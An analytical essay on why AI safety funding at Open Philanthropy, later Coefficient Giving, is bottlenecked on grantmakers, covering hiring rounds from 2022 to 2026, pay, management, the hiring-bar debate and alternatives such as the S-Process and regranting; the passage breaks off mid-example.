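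Suppose that the invented team's four members each spend half their time on active grants, and that an active grant takes four times as long as an ordinary one. Each member now completes five ordinary grants and an average of 1.25 active ones a year. If grants still average $1 million, the team's yearly spending falls from $40 million to $25 million. The team would need between six and seven grantmakers to return to $40 million.

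A funder can thus become short of staff without losing anyone or receiving more applications. The 2026 shortage came partly from a decision to do more demanding work, which the funder's leaders based in part on how soon they expected transformative AI to arrive. Capacity and timelines are therefore harder to treat as rival explanations of spending, because the expectation that AI would arrive sooner increased the need for staff.

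### How much money a new grantmaker moves

Muehlhauser estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and "plausibly >$100 million". The lower figure fits the technical team's record in 2025, when it moved about $47 million per investigator, or about $25 million for each of the six people Coefficient Giving counted on the team that November. A newcomer who moved $100 million would about double the investigators' average, which is more plausible in a year when the funder expected to give about $1 billion to AI work.

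The amount of money a new grantmaker moves can overstate the value they add. They may take over renewals that a colleague would otherwise have approved. Without them, other grants might only be delayed by a year, as Muehlhauser expected, which does less harm than losing the money for good. Moving money to a grant achieves little if it is only slightly better than the next best project. The new employee also takes up the time of managers, approvers and the grants team, and might otherwise have done useful research.

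Suppose, for illustration, that a new grantmaker handles $30 million in a year. Colleagues would have granted $18 million of it anyway, and the other $12 million would have gone out a year later and done 20% less good. The hire then does as much additional good as $2.4 million in grants made now. If the $12 million would otherwise never have gone to anything useful, the gain would be the full $12 million, which is 40% of the $30 million that a recruiter could truthfully cite.

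The amount of money a grantmaker moves can also understate their contribution. It doesn't include the value of turning down a weak project, improving a plan or finding a grantee a good employee. Gross and Agrawal's $1 million is a small part of what Mendel moved, but his advice may have mattered more to that grant than to a far larger renewal.

The technical team's growth is some evidence that extra staff did more than divide up existing work. Mendel wrote in late 2025 that the team's headcount and grants had both roughly tripled in a year, and that the team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. But the team had also launched a large open call that year, and it was judging its own grants, many of them too recent to have shown results.

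### Are there already enough grantmakers?

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, used a rough calculation to question whether AI safety needed more grantmakers. Based on earlier estimates by Stephen McAleese, he assumed that about 1,400 people now worked full-time on AI safety. He estimated that all funders together had about 50 full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28 workers. If the average organisation employed ten people, a figure he got from the chatbot Claude, each grantmaker would have only about three organisations to look after.

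Abramovitch thought one person could handle many more than that. He added that many of the 1,400 worked at AI companies or in government and needed no grants, and that many grants were renewals, which would reduce the workload further.

His inputs were uncertain. The figure of 50 grantmakers came from Hazell, who spent 20 minutes on the estimate and gave a range of 30 to 60, or perhaps 70 to 90 with programme leaders and advisers included. With 1,400 workers, those counts give about 16 to 47 workers per grantmaker. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker "cb" thought 1,400 was too low because McAleese had missed some academics and staff at AI companies. Counting the company staff would raise the ratio but add little to grantmakers' work, since the companies already pay them.

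In a more important reply, the same grantmaker argued that the count should cover the people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them, because active grantmaking brings new people into the field. Hazell had similarly told another reader that the number of workers depends on the number of grantmakers. A commenter called Jo_ added that short grants to independent researchers take more grantmaking time per worker than grants to organisations do.

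Abramovitch was not convinced. He agreed that bringing in new people takes longer, but said that at some ratio, such as one grantmaker per worker, grantmakers would plainly do more good in direct work. By some accounts almost anyone could work on AI safety with funding, so the proposed alternative might never show that there were enough grantmakers. He also thought that having plenty of money and few good projects could be a reason for grantmakers to run projects themselves. Another commenter, David T, thought 28 was low compared with his understanding of fields such as space technology, where assessing a 75-page application takes specialist knowledge. He asked whether AI safety funders made enough use of part-time outside reviewers, a common way to share such work.

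On these rough figures, existing grantmakers could probably look after the current organisations. Aaron Scher argued in July 2026 that whether more grantmakers would make the field larger or better depends mostly on how well active grantmaking works. He said he would want much more evidence of its success before joining a funder, because field-building had usually proved very hard in his experience. He wondered whether the funder had a model of how applicants, money and grantmakers combine to produce impact, and thought that without one, outsiders should be sceptical when grantmakers say they need more capacity.

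Buhl, a commenter who had done some work on starting new organisations, thought that people were usually more effective founding one project themselves than getting others to found a couple, because it is hard to pass on a vision and the people able to carry it out are often already doing something as good. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with active grantmaking, much of it with founders from outside the team's immediate networks, but he did not name the projects or compare their results with those of ordinary grants. Active grantmaking, the part of the work that most needs new staff, therefore has the least public evidence to support it.

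### AI tools in grant work

Software that saves staff time could let each person complete more grants. In early 2026 Coefficient Giving created a full-time job, AI Enablement Lead, for Chris Webster, who trains staff and builds ways for them to use AI. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster 2026) describes several tools his colleagues made. Abhi Kumar of the farm animal welfare team built Grant Copilot, an add-on for Claude that collects information about a grantee, drafts write-ups and helps the grantmaker prepare for a team leader's review. It can also run several AI agents at once on research that would normally take hours. Dylan Matthews built a web application that turns a grant idea into a rough cost-effectiveness estimate, which an investigator still has to check. Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher, reported working five to ten times faster with teams of AI agents.

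Binder's figure is his own estimate for research reports, and work on a whole grant would probably speed up much less. If a grantmaker spends 100 hours on a grant, 40 of them on research and drafting, and AI makes that part five times faster, the total falls to 68 hours. The grantmaker could then make about 47% more grants in the same time. Even if research and drafting took no time, the gain would be only about 67%. The other 60 hours go to work such as talking to founders, judging people and persuading approvers. Active grantmaking probably involves more of that work, so it would gain less from the same tools.

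Webster wrote that the tools still made mistakes and lacked context, and that some tasks took longer with AI. The tools also wrote so badly that he threw away an AI draft of his own post. He warned that people could feel faster while merely producing more text. He did not report any change in the number of grants completed, and neither Kumar nor Binder worked on the AI safety teams. Webster still expected larger changes soon. He predicted that within a year AI agents would have their own accounts at Coefficient Giving and work much like remote colleagues.

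## Hiring technical and governance grantmakers, 2022 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, looked for new AI grantmakers almost every year from 2022 to 2026. From late 2023 it advertised most of its openings widely, but it rarely published how many people it hired. The table lists the main searches for the technical and governance teams.

| Search | Jobs on offer | Applicants | Known result |
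|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, private, from 2022 | Not advertised | Unknown | Alex Lawsen, Trevor Levin and Julian Hazell joined |
| Technical, private, early 2023 | Not advertised | Unknown | Max Nadeau joined |
| Joint GCR round, autumn 2023 | 22 kinds of job in five teams | About 50 technical and 100 governance by late October | 10 to 15 hires expected in all |
| Senior technical search, 2024 | One senior post | Unknown | No hire |
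| Technical round, November 2025 | Grantmakers at three levels | Unknown | Unknown |
| GCR round, spring 2026 | More than ten posts in five teams | Over 1,500 | Unknown |

### Private searches and the joint round of 2023

Luke Muehlhauser had run AI governance grantmaking since about 2019. In an online Open Philanthropy Q&A in October 2023, he wrote that by 2022 there was an "insane amount of stuff to do" and he had time for almost none of it. He ran a couple of private hiring rounds, which brought in Lawsen, Levin and Hazell. By that October, they were three of the five people on the governance team, but Muehlhauser wrote that everyone on it was already overbooked and constantly turning down opportunities.

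Ajeya Cotra began recruiting privately in early 2023, soon after she took up technical grantmaking. She hired one person, Nadeau, who started as a program associate around the beginning of October.

Private searches probably reached only part of the available talent. In the same session, staff said, without exact figures, that only a minority of Open Philanthropy's hires came through referrals or active networking, and that many of its best recruits had no earlier connection with it. If they were right, the AI teams had done their first recruiting without the channel that supplied most of the organisation's staff.

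Open Philanthropy as a whole could recruit, and had added over 30 people in 2023 by the time it opened the joint hiring round on 29 September. The round combined searches by five teams, because one candidate might suit several of them and a single process saved work. Of the 22 openings on a reader's list, three were in governance and four in technical safety, including one for an executive assistant.

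For one of the governance posts, Open Philanthropy wanted someone in Washington to lead its funding of US AI policy advocacy, and it expected the new hire to direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year. Open Philanthropy also warned in the advertisement that it might leave some posts empty if no applicant met its threshold for an offer.

Applications came in slowly for the technical jobs. Around 20 October, 53 people had applied to the technical team and about twice as many to governance. That was about 13 applicants for each kind of technical job and 35 for each kind of governance job. Both totals probably rose a good deal, since the original deadline was 9 November, staff expected many people to apply close to the deadline, and Open Philanthropy later extended the deadline to 27 November.

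Candidates usually spent two to three months in Open Philanthropy's hiring process, which included several interviews and work tests. The joint round took longer: on 27 March 2024, four months after the extended deadline, Berger wrote that the round was very close to finishing and that he expected 10 to 15 hires across several roles. This would be a large addition to the four grantmaking teams, which had a total of about 20 people in October 2023, although some of the recruits were for research and operations.

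As a result, the technical team, whose leader had described the worst shortage in 2023, seems to have grown little over the next year. It had two members in October 2023 and six in November 2025. Mendel said it roughly tripled in the second of those years, which implies it still had only about two members in late 2024. Mendel's figure was approximate, and newcomers may have replaced people who moved to other work.

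### A failed senior search and a second technical team

Open Philanthropy needed a new leader for its technical grants in 2024 because Cotra had decided to spend more time tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. Berger reported that the outside search failed and Favaloro took the job.

Favaloro had first set out to supplement Cotra's grantmaking with a new team. He wrote that he had hired "some great junior grantmakers" and would probably try to hire more after publishing an open call for applications. These first recruits were junior, as Berger had feared, but Favaloro had people to handle the call before he opened it. Cotra had never had the staff to open one.

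The next public search for technical grantmakers opened in the autumn of 2025. Open Philanthropy invited applications by 24 November for posts at all levels of seniority, from senior program associate to senior program officer, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. Candidates could question Nadeau, the one colleague Cotra had found in 2023, at Mox's *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau*, an event in San Francisco.

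Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published the result of this round. In September 2026 it named Matt MacDermott alongside Mendel as a grantmaker on a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, but did not say when MacDermott had joined.

### The 2026 round and present team sizes

In March 2026 Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving aimed to hire about 70 people that year across all its work. The GCR division began its part of this hiring with an announcement on the EA Forum, which described the division as "acutely capacity-constrained" and advertised for more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists across five teams. The roles were in governance, capacity building, biosecurity, the division's executive team and Short Timelines Special Projects (a new group for work that matters most if transformative AI arrives within a few years), but none were on the technical team.

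The governance team had the most varied openings. Coefficient Giving's job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, listed roles for general grantmakers, specialists in American policy, a China specialist fluent in Mandarin, an information security specialist and a chief of staff for Muehlhauser. Berger had admitted to staffing information security too slowly. By spring 2026 the field had a dedicated grantmaker, Abbey Chaver, whom Coefficient Giving profiled in *Day in the Life Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmakers* to attract applicants.

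On 13 May, Muehlhauser wrote that the organisation had moved the application deadline from 17 May to 24 May because of "insufficient applications". A month later, an unsuccessful applicant posted a rejection email that gave the final number of applications as over 1,500. The statements could both be true if many people applied in the last days, or if "insufficient" referred to strong applications or to particular posts.

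Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how many people it hired from this round or in 2026 overall. In September, Oehlsen wrote that the division was "hiring aggressively" but did not give the number of hires or team sizes. She named one senior recruit, Caleb Watney, who had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank. According to its newsletter, Coefficient Giving made him managing director of public policy, in charge of its American AI policy work, its economic growth fund and its government relations, so only part of his time adds to AI capacity.

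According to the job advertisement, each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. The division's AI and biosecurity commitments came to about $416 million in 2025. If the advertised average applies to that year, the division had at most about 40 grantmakers, twice the number on its grantmaking teams in autumn 2023. The actual number may have been well below 40, since the advertisement gave only a lower limit for the average.

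Hiring also had to replace people who left. Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, who had worked on broad questions of AI strategy, departed in 2025. Berger then saw a growing need for researchers who could turn outside theory into plans for grants. Coefficient Giving advertised for such researchers in 2026 under the title *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, and especially welcomed candidates who could lead a research team. Hazell left the governance team in the spring of 2026. Claire Zabel, who had led capacity building in 2023, moved to the short-timelines team, which also needed grantmakers.

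### Why hiring was slow

Muehlhauser put off hiring for several years because he did not know what his team should do. He explained in October 2023 that his strategic priorities had shifted rapidly, and that it had seemed unfair to give someone a job that might disappear through no fault of their own. He called the delay a mistake and wished he had begun to expand the team "at least as early as 2021".

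His worry made more sense for specialists than for generalists. Someone hired to work on one country's AI laws may have little to do if the team drops that subject, but someone who can investigate many kinds of grant can move to the team's next subject. Staff on Open Philanthropy's AI teams already did projects for one another. An extra colleague might also have helped Muehlhauser settle the strategy sooner.

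The technical team had more trouble hiring. After its first grantmakers left, Open Philanthropy struggled to attract technical people who wanted to focus on grants instead of research. Nadeau asked in the October session how a career in grantmaking compared with one in research, where papers and degrees give others a public record to judge. Cotra agreed that grantmakers have to shape their own careers much more than researchers do, but thought her years at Open Philanthropy had done more for her than graduate school or an engineering job at an AI company would have. She had met people in industry, universities and government, and had learned to refuse requests and give hard feedback.

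Having to refuse requests is another reason to avoid grantmaking. Another participant, who found grantmaking more stressful than most jobs in effective altruism, said it was uncomfortable to reject people one may know socially. He said grantmakers also get little feedback on whether they chose well and deal with people who have strong incentives to manipulate them. Cotra felt much of the same stress, though she had found research harder.

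#### Pay

AI companies offered technical candidates research jobs that paid much more than grantmaking. Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that it wanted pay to be neither the main reason to join nor the main reason to leave. It aimed for the 75th percentile of salaries in a survey of other large foundations, and did not try to match technology or finance companies.

A reader pointed out that some nonprofits also paid technical safety researchers more than this benchmark. Open Philanthropy agreed, moderately raised the advertised pay for its technical associates, and planned a separate pay scale for technical staff.

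In 2023, a generalist working remotely on the governance team could expect $116,000 to $144,000, including a retirement contribution, and a senior program associate could expect $144,000. In 2026, the division offered senior program associates $151,800 to $189,000, depending on team and location. This was about 6% to 32% more than the 2023 senior figure, before adjusting for inflation. Senior program officers could earn up to $319,500 in 2026.

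The pay gap with AI companies remained very large. Berger wrote in March 2026 that some of the people he wanted to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at those companies, and that they considered this work about as useful as grantmaking. He ruled out matching those sums but was considering changes to make pay more competitive.

The cost of higher salaries looks small compared with the grants. Paying a new grantmaker an extra $300,000 a year would equal 1% of the $30 million that Muehlhauser expected a recruit to move. Giving 40 colleagues the same raise would bring the total to about $12 million, a little over 1% of the division's expected giving in 2026. Whether the raises would be worth it depends on how many more good people they would attract. Higher pay would do little to attract someone who prefers research, and even with a raise of this size, grantmakers would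 still earn far less than the companies offer.

#### Managers

The shortage of managers, which Muehlhauser had named as a limit on junior hiring, also held back recruitment. Hazell had suggested another reason for caution, which is that a research manager can check a paper before it is published, but a busy manager may find it hard to check a grantmaker's judgement about where a large sum should go. Funders therefore hire grantmakers more slowly and take longer to give them full authority.

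Open Philanthropy had done little to prepare new leaders on the GCR side. Before January 2024, its four most senior GCR program leaders had each been with the organisation for at least five years, and three of them for eight or more. Berger thought their long service reflected well on early recruiting, but was also a sign that he had given others too few chances to lead. Howie Lempel then became interim head of the division, and by March 2025 Oehlsen was taking on its AI work as well as her existing duties. Berger wrote in his letter that month that several interim leaders had served at once during 2024 and that some teams still had no permanent lead.

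The decision not to hire in 2021 probably made this shortage worse. Oehlsen and Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, both joined in 2021 without managing anyone and were running large parts of the organisation by 2025. A governance grantmaker hired in 2021 would have had about five years' experience by 2026, when Hazell said people with roughly six years or more were the hardest to find. A funder that hires too few juniors may be short of managers several years later, even if it has plenty of applicants by then.

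Hiring experienced grantmakers from other funders can fill only part of the gap because, by Hazell's estimate in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), few people anywhere do this work. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* said the field would need dozens more grantmakers. If several funders try to grow at once, most of their recruits will have to come from other occupations and learn the job from the same few experienced people.

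Recruiting also took staff time. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) described putting an "unusual amount of effort" into finding and evaluating candidates. In summer 2026 the organisation advertised for several recruiters, including some to manage hiring rounds. More recruiters could take over some of this work from program staff, but a team leader still has to judge whether a candidate can do the job.

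### The dispute over the hiring bar

A reader asked in October 2023 why a single hire should matter when so many people wanted to work at Open Philanthropy. The reader supposed that the best few in a large group of applicants with similar values would be about equally good, so if one withdrew, the next would do nearly as well.

Eli Rose, a senior program associate in capacity building, said this did not match his experience. In his team's earlier rounds, it had often seemed that Open Philanthropy would not have hired anyone without the top one to three candidates. He had also seen rounds end without a hire. A colleague who had run about four rounds agreed that losing the top few would have meant no hires or significantly fewer hires. Rose added that the technical jobs would probably attract far fewer people than similar research jobs at AI companies, partly because of pay.

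Rose acknowledged that his account depended on how Open Philanthropy judged its applicants. He wrote that the organization might be making a mistake and guessed, without much confidence, that its bar had been "somewhat too high in the past". He thought uncertainty about strategy had raised the bar, because a team that doesn't know what it will need looks for people with a wide variety of skills. Such uncertainty had earlier discouraged Muehlhauser from hiring.

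#### Runners-up and managers

The argument returned in May 2026, after Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that "we routinely close rounds with fewer hires than we'd planned for". Robi Rahman, a commenter, asked why the organisation did not make an offer to the runner-up. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that it hired nobody below a high bar for fit with the role. Often too few applicants cleared that bar, as far as staff could tell in the limited time both sides had for the process. He had several reasons for keeping the bar high and named one, that managers had little time and other valuable uses for it.

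An anonymous commenter doubted that this could justify leaving millions of dollars unspent for a year. The commenter wanted to hear the other reasons and feared that some people set the bar too high because they liked belonging to an elite organisation. Rahman later added that if managers were scarce, Muehlhauser should hire more of them. Another reader, VeryJerry, proposed keeping hiring rounds open longer or accepting slightly weaker candidates.

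A weak hire could do more harm than the first complaint implies. A manager who spends many extra hours correcting one person's work has less time to approve other people's grants or help a stronger newcomer become independent. But Muehlhauser did not say how much supervision a slightly weaker candidate would need, and a small difference at hiring might disappear after a few months of practice. Rahman's solution was harder than it sounded because Coefficient Giving had the most trouble finding experienced managers.

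#### What level of experience the jobs needed

Scott Alexander questioned whether the advertisements described the right people. He had understood from Hazell that grantmakers needed about six years of experience. If so, he wrote, the organisation should state this in the advertisements, because otherwise thousands of able people would put effort into applications it was unlikely to accept. He had largely stopped encouraging suitable friends to apply for such jobs.

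Muehlhauser replied that only senior and specialist posts usually required several years of work experience. He cited four people from his own team, including Levin and Hazell, who he said had all moved large sums and contributed to strategy within 18 months. Hazell denied meaning that every grantmaker must be senior, but said that many bright applicants who cared about the work lacked important traits it required.

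Another commenter, Jenna Parr, wrote in September that all four of Muehlhauser's examples had attended Harvard or Oxford. The examples show that grantmakers can succeed without long experience, but if Parr was right, they are a poor guide to an ordinary graduate's chances. The 2026 advertisement asked for familiarity with the field of catastrophic risks but strongly encouraged people unsure of their qualifications to apply.

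#### Over 1,500 applications

Coefficient Giving told a rejected applicant by email that it had received over 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them. The applicant posted the email and took it as proof that the shortage of grantmakers was imaginary. If the round produced ten hires, fewer than 1 in 150 applications succeeded. An earlier critic, AnonSoothsayer, had estimated that each post must attract at least ten qualified people.

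The total of 1,500 applications is weak evidence of how many applicants were qualified. It covered biosecurity and general management as well as AI grantmaking, and a simple online form may attract many people who know little about the work. AnonSoothsayer conceded that most applications were probably AI-written and came from people with no knowledge of the field, and gave no evidence for the figure of ten. The total does rule out a general lack of interest in working at Coefficient Giving, so if staff were right about the shortage, they lacked applicants who could meet their standard.

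The email also described that standard in more detail than the usual phrase about fit. Stronger candidates had meaningful earlier contact with AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, proposed projects that were plausibly important and neglected, and reasoned well under uncertainty in a short written assignment. Valuing prior contact with the field favours people already in its networks. The other two qualities are closer to a grantmaker's daily work, but assessors using a brief exercise can easily misjudge someone who would learn quickly.

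Coefficient Giving's high hiring standard may also draw strong candidates away from the rest of the field. In the 2023 session, a reader said they had heard leaders of other effective altruism groups complain that their best candidates kept joining Open Philanthropy. If a new grantmaker would otherwise have founded a charity or managed researchers, the field loses that work. The additional recruits hired under a slightly lower standard might be a smaller loss, because some of them would have had less valuable alternatives.

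Neither side had the evidence to settle the dispute. Staff saw how their hires performed, but not how the runners-up would have done in the same jobs. A funder could learn more by following rejected finalists who went on to make grants elsewhere, or by giving a small trial to candidates who were narrowly rejected. Peter Slattery, another commenter, proposed such a trial, in which people would start with very small grants or part-time work and the best would gradually receive larger budgets. He thought it might also attract candidates unwilling to go through a long application without knowing whether they would like the work.

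## Ways to move more money with the same staff

A funder that cannot hire enough grantmakers can still increase the amount of money each existing grantmaker moves. It can make larger grants, have part-time outsiders help judge proposals, give other people budgets to spend, or check proposals less closely. If Coefficient Giving used these methods too little, its shortage of grantmakers was partly a result of its own choices.

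### Larger and longer grants

The simplest method is to give proven groups more money for longer. One three-year grant replaces three annual ones, and a grant twice the size rarely takes twice the work. Hazell described ways to enlarge a grant without giving up control. A grantmaker can extend the grant period, ask the applicant to budget for more of the most promising work, or make the second half conditional on agreed milestones.

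Coefficient Giving already makes very large grants. Its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research was nearly half as large as everything the technical team gave in 2025. But few groups can use that much money well, and a funder that backs only proven groups will stop finding new ones. A rule that favoured large grants would have excluded MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, at the start. MATS was a side project of some Stanford-affiliated students when Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019. It had no permanent full-time staff, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

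Larger grants also make groups more dependent on one funder. The collapse of FTX showed how disruptive losing a large funder can be, and if Coefficient Giving suddenly withdrew, its funding would be even harder to replace.

### Part-time reviewers

In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, David T suggested using part-time outside reviewers, but added that it might be hard to find AI specialists who work in the field and are independent of the applicants.

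Part-time reviewers are easier to recruit than full-time grantmakers, since many researchers will give ten hours a week but do not want to leave research. However, a funder must spend about as long checking the judgement of someone who works ten hours a week as of someone who works forty, and gets a quarter of the work. Part-timers also tend to leave sooner. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder that has relied mostly on part-time managers, simplified their task by having one manager score each application from −5 to +5. Colleagues could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold.

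### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has taken the part-time method furthest. It organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and most of the money goes to reducing risks from AI. Its "S-Process" works as follows:

1. An applicant fills in one form, which also requests an early payment called a Speculation Grant. Trusted people whom Tallinn or a fund adviser has chosen decide on these requests. Approval guarantees the applicant a place in the main round.
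2. The fund recruits temporary evaluators, called recommenders. They declare conflicts of interest, and their colleagues vote on who must stay out of which decisions.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for each group, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows. The curve can fall or stay level but cannot rise.
4. The recommenders discuss the applications, especially those on which they disagree most, and revise their curves.
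5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he wants to defer to each of them.
6. Software lets the recommenders take turns assigning money to whichever group each values most at that point. Tallinn can then adjust the results.

Suppose a recommender thinks the first $200,000 given to group A would do more good than any grant to group B, but that further money to A would do less good than a grant to B. The software gives A $200,000 on the recommender's behalf and then funds B. If a colleague has already given A $200,000, the recommender's money goes to B from the start.

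According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the process tends to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone quite likes, so a project does not need majority support. That year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, received a recommendation of about $1.6 million. Nearly all of it came from three recommenders on a special track concerned with freedom, while the six on the main track contributed only $46,000. This approach helps unusual projects, but it also means that a harmful one needs only one enthusiast. Recommenders publicly disowned two of the 2025 recommendations, including $667,000 for Ovelle Bio.

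The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants have grown but remain small beside Coefficient Giving's. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $21.29 million for the second round of 2023, including $9.62 million organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. In 2025 twelve recommenders allocated $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. For 2026 the fund expected $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds, at most about 4% of what Coefficient Giving planned to give to AI work.

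The fund asks each recommender for about 30 hours of work. At that rate, the twelve recommenders of 2025 allocated about $95,000 per hour. A full-time grantmaker who works 1,800 hours a year and moves $30 million allocates about $17,000 per hour. At the technical team's 2025 average of $47 million, the figure is about $26,000.

Much of this advantage may not be real. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he always spent more than 30 hours, and sometimes several times more. If all twelve recommenders spent 90 hours each, the fund's figure would fall to about $32,000 per hour, not far above the technical team's. The hours counted for the fund also leave out its own staff and the people who decide on Speculation Grants, while the grantmakers' hours include advising grantees and searching for new ones.

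By 2026 the fund was short of evaluators' time too. Recommenders faced over 200 applications even after a first filter, so a recommender with 30 hours would have had about nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody could keep track of so many and that the process was "clearly breaking down". He also said he would gladly have seen his choices receive vastly more money than the round had. The fund was therefore short of both money and time, whereas Coefficient Giving said it was mainly short of time. The method saves evaluators' hours, but applicants wait for a final answer because a round takes six to eight months. Speculation Grants partly make up for the delay, since most groups receive them within a month of approval.

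### Regranting

Manifund, a platform founded in 2023, runs a regranting programme for AI safety in which each regrantor decides independently. It publishes its grants and can complete one within days. By one rough count, the whole platform moved about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025 with the equivalent of one full-time employee.

Those grants averaged about $26,000, so a funder would need to make about 39,000 of them to move $1 billion. Manifund's method therefore suits small, early projects, which Coefficient Giving's governance team preferred to leave to others, but it would not by itself raise Coefficient Giving's total much. A regrantor who decides alone may also favour friends, or fund a project that others have rejected for a good reason they cannot make public. Open publication gives some protection against favouritism but does little about the second risk.

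Open Philanthropy used regranting on a much larger scale in its $150 million Regranting Challenge, which it completed in 2023 with co-funding from Lucinda Southworth. The challenge gave money to other organisations' grantmakers. Berger explained that Open Philanthropy could not, and should not need to, start a programme for every problem worth working on. One recipient used its budget to support a large clinical trial of a tuberculosis vaccine.

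The $150 million was about six times what Open Philanthropy recommended in technical AI safety grants in 2022, so Open Philanthropy was willing to entrust large sums to outsiders. But the Challenge was meant to reach fields in which it had no programme, and those fields had experienced grantmakers to choose from. AI safety had few grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving employed many of them. Regranting could still have helped if the funder had given budgets to researchers or policy specialists who had never been grantmakers. Choosing them would have taken the funder time, and some of them would have had less time for their own work.

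In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who had helped run several smaller funds, announced Lightcone Commons, a platform that combines regranting with the S-Process. Donors can share evaluators or bring their own. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, which avoids the overload that Mowshowitz described. They receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3% for handling legal and payment work. On a first round of about $20 million, evaluators would receive $400,000 and the platform $600,000. Moskovitz was reportedly among the first donors, alongside Tallinn, so some of his money may reach AI safety groups without using Coefficient Giving's staff time. Recommendations are due around 23 October 2026, too late to affect most of that year's spending.

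### Why well-known groups still lacked money

Scott Alexander was a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and he drew on this experience when he challenged Muehlhauser's post in May 2026. He argued that if the fund's quick, common-sense evaluations work, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same. If they do not, he said, the fund does more harm than good and should stop, and he would want to know so that he could stop helping it. He could not see how the fund could be doing good while Coefficient Giving begged for grantmakers and good groups still lacked money.

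Of the five groups that he thought could absorb an extra $10 million, Palisade, Apollo and METR study dangerous abilities or behaviour in AI models. The others were MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, mostly within the past year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended money for four of them in 2025:

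| Group | Total recommended | Part that required matching donations |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | $200,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | None |

These recommendations totaled about $2.75 million, and more than half of that depended on the groups raising money elsewhere. The fund could identify the groups quickly but could not come close to meeting the needs Alexander saw.

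In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the first of Muehlhauser's four reasons for such gaps was that a group might want other donors. Bringing in other donors is one purpose of the matching pledges in the table, and groups could choose to be funded this way. But choosing a matching pledge also improved a group's evaluation, so Palisade's large pledge does not prove that it cared about independence. Hiring grantmakers at Coefficient Giving would close such a gap only if they brought in other donors, which Coefficient Giving was also trying to do.

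The cost-effectiveness bar was another limit on grantmaking. Alexander had claimed only that giving the five groups more money would be net positive. Such grants could still fall below the bar, so he and Muehlhauser could both be right. If the funder held the money back because of the bar, it had decided that a later grant would probably be better than one available at the time.

A grantmaker could agree in advance to pay a group more if it made certain hires or met a milestone. Staff would then only have to check whether the group had done so, rather than reassess it because it had found new uses for money since its last grant. Plans that nobody foresaw would still need a full assessment.

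The queue for renewals fits the staff-shortage explanation best. But the funder could extend a waiting group's existing budget, which would take little staff time and prevent layoffs, though it would not pay for growth. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published the number of groups in the queue or the amounts they wanted, so outsiders cannot tell how much funding was delayed.

Muehlhauser suggested that in some cases Alexander might not have heard that a group had just won a large grant. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), which introduces a shared database for funders, describes the same problem. A donor has to email a group to find out whether it still needs money, and every new donor repeats the same research. Another commenter, Larks, proposed that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. For groups Coefficient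 Giving already knew, this might take little time and help the fund choose better, although grantees may have shared some of the information in confidence.

Muehlhauser was cautious about the fund's record. He did not know many of its latest grantees, but many others had already received funding from Coefficient Giving. In some cases he had specific information that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same choices. He also thought that nearly all the fund's grants were responses to applications rather than active grantmaking.

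His reply explains how both funders could be doing useful work. Temporary evaluators can judge well-known groups quickly, partly because others have already studied them, but they have little time to find a founder for a needed project that nobody has started. Alexander's argument therefore shows that Coefficient Giving could probably have given more to known groups without many new grantmakers, if it had been willing to accept a lower return or investigate less, but it does not show that the funder had enough staff.

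### Whether to investigate less

Buhl, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, suspected that Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers because it expected each one to form a detailed opinion of every grant. Buhl asked why it should hire more people instead of lowering this standard. Hazell replied on 29 June 2026 that AI safety funders as a whole seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year earlier, though he said this was only his impression and did not fully answer the question. If he was right, some of the rise in giving in 2026 came from lighter checks rather than new staff.

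In a simple example, a team has 2,000 hours to review 100 good proposals and 100 worthless ones, all for grants of the same size. A thorough investigation of one proposal takes 40 hours and always gives the right answer. A light one takes 10 hours, and a team relying on it approves 80% of the good proposals and 20% of the worthless ones.

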